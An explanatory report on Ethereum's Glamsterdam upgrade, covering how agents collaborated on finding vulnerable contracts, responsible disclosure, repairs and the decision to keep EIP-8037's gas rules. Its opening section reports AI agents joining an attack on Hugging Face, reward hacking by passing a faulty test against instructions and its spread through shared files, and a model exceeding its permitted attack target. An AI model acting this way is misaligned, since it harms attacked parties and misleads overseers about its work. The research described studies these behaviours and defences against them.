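Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Chiang compared this incident with the October episode. An authorised board like the Ethereum one has human owners who choose its purpose, decide which agents take part and can shut it down.

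Agents on an authorised board can still mislead one another. In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and each agent also held information that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models only 17 to 36 per cent.

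The same could happen with notes about a contract. Several agents might write that it is safe because its transaction always fails when gas runs short, while another has found a case where the transaction succeeds. That observation should settle the matter, but the agents may side with the majority.

Copying can also spread bad methods. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code that gave the wrong answer just to pass, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected.

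When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they shared a file with teammates, 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The cheat showed them a method that worked, and the "accepted" label suggested that it was allowed.

The effect varied between models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. OpenAI found a similar contrast when it tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Nobody has disclosed which models the October agents used, so outsiders can't tell how susceptible they were.

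Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82 per cent copied one that the file marked as accepted.

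In a search of contracts, the nearest equivalent to Vaid's cheat is a test that seems to show harm but starts from conditions no real transaction could produce. If someone marks a candidate flaw as confirmed on the board because of such a test, other agents may use the same trick on other contracts. Having someone else rerun the test won't catch this, so a reviewer has to check the starting conditions before the candidate is confirmed. Vaid likewise recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

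The pressure to cheat may be weaker when agents search contracts for flaws. Vaid's agents could never pass every test honestly, but an agent examining a contract can correctly report that it found no problem. This only reduces the pressure if the agent's instructions treat that as a good result. The habit of cheating also faded when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. Given a new problem and an empty file, 39 per cent of these new agents cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if it had seen an empty file. But on a board that keeps everything, a new agent can find the original cheat again.

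This is a problem for lists of rejected candidates like the one the Foundation's agents use. Agents need to know which ideas others have ruled out, but they don't need the misleading tests. A board could record each idea and the reason for rejecting it, and show the test only to reviewers. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from a shared record stops agents from copying them.

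## Disclosure, repairs and the decision to keep the gas rules

When developers postponed the Hoodi upgrade on 22 October 2026, ChainSecurity was already privately notifying the owners of its 13 examples of at-risk contracts, and the Ethereum Foundation had been contacting the most affected teams since August. But owners couldn't be sure what they would have to repair, because the client teams might still change EIP-8037.

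### Telling the owners

Responsible disclosure means telling the owners of vulnerable software privately, so that they can fix it before anyone publishes the details. How long the private stage lasts depends partly on how many people have to act. On 1 November 2021, ChainSecurity told OpenZeppelin about a flaw in OpenZeppelin's library of token code, and the details were public eleven days later. OpenZeppelin could correct the library alone, although contracts already built from the old version kept the old code. In April 2022, ChainSecurity told the exchange Curve and other affected projects about a flaw in some of Curve's pools, and it published its post-mortem in October. That flaw was in deployed contracts that other projects relied on, so several teams had to protect themselves.

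Glamsterdam is closer to the Curve case, with many unrelated teams and a single deadline for all of them.

A repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, because when a project points its proxy at new logic, anyone can compare the old code with the new. If other projects copied the old code, an attacker then knows which contracts to look at. For an ordinary flaw, all the owners therefore have to repair their copies at nearly the same time. If the flaw can't be exploited until the Glamsterdam fork, they can make the repairs one after another before then, but an attacker can use the same weeks to prepare.

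Some owners can't be contacted, because a contract's address doesn't include contact details and its author may have been anonymous or may have moved on. Publishing a list of vulnerable contracts might reach them, but it would also inform attackers. In his 6 November post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, van der Wijden instead directed readers to ChainSecurity's explanation and an online tool, so that owners could look into the problem without waiting to be contacted.

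### Contracts that their owners can change

ChainSecurity completed a broader assessment on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026), it found 200 issues and rated three high, 30 medium, 167 low and none critical. The firm said 24 of the issues require a contract upgrade or a migration, and that configuration changes can address most of the other 176.

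A configuration change doesn't change the contract's code. For example, a contract that forwards a fixed 10,000 gas to an inner call may keep that figure in storage, where an administrator can raise it in one transaction. Other settings are outside the contract, such as the gas limit that a project's website suggests to users or that its relayer sets. Raising a suggested limit is quick, but a hostile sender can ignore it.

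An upgrade takes longer because the project has to write new logic, test it, and have someone else review it. The new logic has to pass tests under both the current and the new gas rules, because it may be live for weeks before the fork. Whoever controls the proxy then has to approve the change, which in some projects requires a vote by the project's token holders. If the vote takes five days and the timelock another two, the repair takes effect a week after the code is ready.

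Upgrading a contract in a hurry can create new flaws. The new logic has to read each stored value from the slot where the old logic put it. If a programmer adds a variable in the wrong place, the contract may read one value as another. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025), a study of how contract upgrades go wrong, sorted 37 real security incidents into eight types of risk. It found that the public had overlooked four of the eight and had no mitigation for them. A preliminary search for these risks found 31,407 related issues. An emergency upgrade could be more dangerous than a low-severity problem in a contract that holds little money.

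### Contracts that nobody can change

If a contract has no proxy and no adjustable settings, its owner can only change how people use it, for example by moving them to a corrected version. If the danger concerns unfinished operations, such as claims awaiting payment, the owner or the users can complete them before the fork so that an attacker has nothing left to interfere with. This works only if people stop opening new claims in the old contract.

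Otherwise users have to take their money out themselves. The Foundation's blog published one such warning on 6 December, about an unrelated problem. Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso wrote that BN254, a mathematical curve that several privacy systems depend on, "should now be treated as insecure". Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not at risk. Drake and Sanso recommended that users of one affected service withdraw calmly over the coming weeks, using a separate transaction for each deposit, and told them to expect fake websites and fake offers of recovery.

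Unlike that warning, a warning about a contract that Glamsterdam endangers would let users act before the danger existed, if they heard about it and the withdrawal function still worked. People who have forgotten a deposit or don't follow Ethereum news would probably miss the warning, and only a change to the upgrade could protect them.

### How many contracts, and how much money

Published figures for the size of the problem range from "a few" to 15,000, largely because some sources counted projects while others counted issues or contracts. Van der Wijden wrote on 6 November that "a few projects" would be vulnerable. Twelve days later, ChainSecurity counted 200 issues. CoinLab's *Glamsterdam could affect up to 15,000 Ethereum contracts* (2026) reports that an Ethereum developer put the upper estimate at 10,000 to 15,000 contracts. *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at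 Risk* (Brooks, 2026) also uses the 15,000 figure.

A project may have one contract or thousands. Many come from factories, which are contracts that deploy copies of a standard program, for example one for each user. An issue in the standard program affects every copy. If ChainSecurity's 200 issues covered all 15,000 contracts, the average would be 75 contracts per issue, though a few heavily copied programs would probably account for most of the contracts.

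"Affected" is also a broader category than "vulnerable", because the upper estimate is for compatibility and can include contracts that only need a higher gas limit. ChainSecurity's ratings are consistent with this, since 167 of its 200 issues (83.5 per cent) were rated low. EconoTimes does not report how many of the 24 issues that need an upgrade or migration were among the 33 rated high or medium. That figure would give outsiders a better measure of the danger than the number of contracts affected.

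None of these figures measures how much money the contracts hold, and a large number of contracts can hold very little. Suppose a factory made 12,000 copies of a payment-splitting contract. If 11,900 are empty and the other 100 hold $20 each, the group holds $2,000, less than many single contracts. Abandoned contracts stay in the count because Ethereum never deletes them. Projects that hold a lot of money are also more likely to have a team that answers messages and a proxy that lets the team make repairs.

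A contract with a large balance may have only part of it at risk. If an attacker can spoil one user's pending claim, that claim and any others like it are at risk, but the remaining deposits may be safe. The amount at risk can also change quickly, because a contract that is empty during the review may receive a deposit the next day, and a repair ends a contract's exposure even if its balance stays the same. A useful estimate would therefore include its date, the functions concerned and whether it excludes contracts already repaired by their owners. EconoTimes' account of the assessment gives no total for the money at risk.

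No published source links these counts to the agents' message board. EconoTimes credits the 200 issues to ChainSecurity's assessment and does not mention the board, and CoinLab attributes the larger estimate to a developer. The two researchers may have passed findings to ChainSecurity, but the public evidence does not show that their agents found any of the issues in either total.

### The case for changing the rules

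Developers could repair the contracts one by one, or they could revise EIP-8037 or remove it from Glamsterdam. People who favoured changing the upgrade argued that it was unfair to leave the repairs to the contracts' authors, who had written working code that the upgrade would make unsafe and that some of them couldn't alter. They thought the developers changing the rules should do any extra work.

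They could also doubt that repairs would reach every contract. ChainSecurity had 13 examples on 13 October and 200 issues on 18 November. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first covered real cases of a particular danger and the second included many minor problems. But the list was growing in the weeks before the decision, so it was probably incomplete. A change to the protocol would also protect contracts that nobody had examined.

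There was a precedent from 2019, when ChainSecurity discovered that the Constantinople upgrade would lower the gas cost of storage writes so much that a contract receiving a payment could call back into the sender before the sender had finished. The payment functions involved had been safe only because they gave the recipient too little gas to do this. Ethereum's developers removed the proposal responsible, EIP-1283, from the upgrade before it took effect on mainnet.

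Ethereum also didn't urgently need larger blocks. The base fee averaged 0.08 gwei in early 2026, less than a hundredth of the 10 gwei in ethereum.org's worked example, which suggests that users were hardly competing for block space. Developers could have gone ahead with proposer-builder separation and access lists, left the block gas limit near 60 million, and revisited state prices in a later fork.

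Thompson (2026), in *Ethereum Split Over Glamsterdam Gas Compatibility Fixes*, reported on 10 November that developers were divided over two proposals for keeping the new prices while protecting old contracts, versioned opcodes and separate credits. An opcode is a single instruction in a contract's code. Versioning would presumably let deployed contracts keep an instruction's old behaviour while new contracts got the new one. The separate credits proposal, judging by its name, would have the network account for some gas separately, so that it could not disrupt calculations in contracts written before the fork.

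### The case for keeping them

Removing EIP-8037 would have cost Ethereum most of the planned increase in capacity. At a block limit of 200 million gas, the proposal's authors projected that the state would grow by 387 GiB a year under the old prices, against a target of 120 GiB. If growth rises in proportion to the limit, the highest limit that meets the target without the new prices is

200 million × 120 ÷ 387 ≈ 62 million gas.

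That is almost exactly the present limit, and here the situation differs from Constantinople. Developers could give up the discount in EIP-1283 without endangering anything else, but the scaling plan depended on EIP-8037.

The advantage is modest. At a gas limit of 200 million, the state would grow from its January 2026 size to the point where nodes slow down in about eight months under the old prices, and in about twenty months in the worst case under the new ones. EIP-8037 gives developers about another year to find a more lasting solution.

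Setting gas costs too low can itself be dangerous. Before the Berlin upgrade of April 2021, ChainSecurity found an attack that could force nodes to spend 75 to 90 seconds executing a single block, far longer than a 12-second slot. Developers fixed it with EIP-2929, which raised the gas cost of accessing state. As with Glamsterdam, keeping the network safe meant changing gas costs that some contracts might have relied on.

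A revised EIP-8037 could also have broken a different set of contracts. Suppose developers had decided to return the state gas for an emptied slot at the end of the transaction instead of immediately. Some contracts fill an empty slot as a lock when a function starts and clear it when the function ends. A transaction that used such a lock five times would need 97,920 units of state gas under the current design, because each use could draw on the gas returned by the last. Under the revised design it would need five times as much, or 489,600 units. Transactions that complete under the current design could then run out of state gas, and somebody would have to search again for vulnerable contracts.

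Versioned instructions have a different problem, which is that much of the new state appears in old contracts, for example when a token that has existed for years gains a new holder. If old contracts kept both their old prices and their old behaviour, that growth would continue as before. If they kept only the old behaviour, client teams would have to maintain two sets of gas rules indefinitely and make them work together whenever an old contract called a new one. It would also be unclear which rules should apply to copies made by an old factory contract after the fork, since they would be new contracts containing old code.

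Basis Desk's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade Risks Breaking 15K Apps* (2026) estimated that removing the changes would delay both Glamsterdam and Ethereum's later move to quantum-resistant cryptography by four to six months. Basis Desk's articles are AI-generated, so the estimate should be treated with some caution, but it roughly fits the upgrade's history. Developers finalised EIP-8037 in May, and Glamsterdam reached Sepolia about five months later, in October. The move to new cryptography was also becoming more urgent. On 23 November, Kev Wedderburn wrote on the Foundation's blog that AI models had begun to improve on decades-old algorithms and that he expected the same in the mathematics behind cryptography.

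Leaving the question open also discouraged repairs. A project could not finish testing a repair while the rules might still change, and a team that acted early risked doing the work twice. It made sense for each owner to wait, but if they all did, the postponement would produce few repairs. Deciding either to keep or to change the rules would have removed this reason to wait.

The case for keeping the gas rules grew stronger once ChainSecurity found that configuration changes could address most of the issues. But it depends on owners making the other repairs before mainnet upgrades. Keeping the rules also leaves people with money in vulnerable contracts that nobody has found, or that nobody can repair, worse off than a revision might have.

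### The decision and the new dates

On 26 November, eight days after ChainSecurity finished its assessment, developers on the 192nd All Core Developers Consensus call decided to proceed "without any protocol changes", in the words of the Ethereum Foundation's announcement. Execution teams, which write the software that runs transactions, would keep the current EIP-8037 (EconoTimes, *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation*, 2026). EIP-8038 also stayed the same (Chowdhary, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, 2026).

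Hoodi is due to upgrade on 15 December 2026 at 19:12:24 UTC, 50 days after the original date. Its gas limit will rise to 200 million at the same time, an increase that developers called off in October but have since restored to the plan. The test will show how node software handles the larger limit. Project teams will also be able to test repaired contracts under the new rules on Hoodi, as they already can on Sepolia. A successful upgrade won't show whether the owners of the affected mainnet contracts have finished their repairs.

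Developers have not set a mainnet date. On 20 November, *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade May Slip Into 2027* (Smith, 2026) reported that mainnet might not upgrade until 2027, which is now close to certain because Hoodi upgrades in mid-December. A later Basis Desk article, *Ethereum Devs Set Glamsterdam Hoodi Fork for Dec. 15* (2026), gives projects until 10 January to finish their repairs and puts the mainnet upgrade in mid-January at the earliest. That article is also AI-generated, and the Foundation has not announced either date.

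If they are right, a fork on 15 January would come only five days after the last repairs. That is enough if the repairs take effect by 10 January. If the new code is only ready by then, a project with a seven-day timelock would still be running the old logic when the rules changed. The weeks before the deadline also include the end-of-year holidays, when fewer people may vote and reviewers may be harder to find.

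The postponement has nevertheless given owners more time. If Glamsterdam had moved at Fusaka's pace, they would have had eight weeks between ChainSecurity's warning and the mainnet fork. A fork on 15 January would give them more than thirteen weeks. The mainnet date is still open, so developers can delay it if an important repair is late. But the more readily they do so, the less reason slow projects have to hurry.
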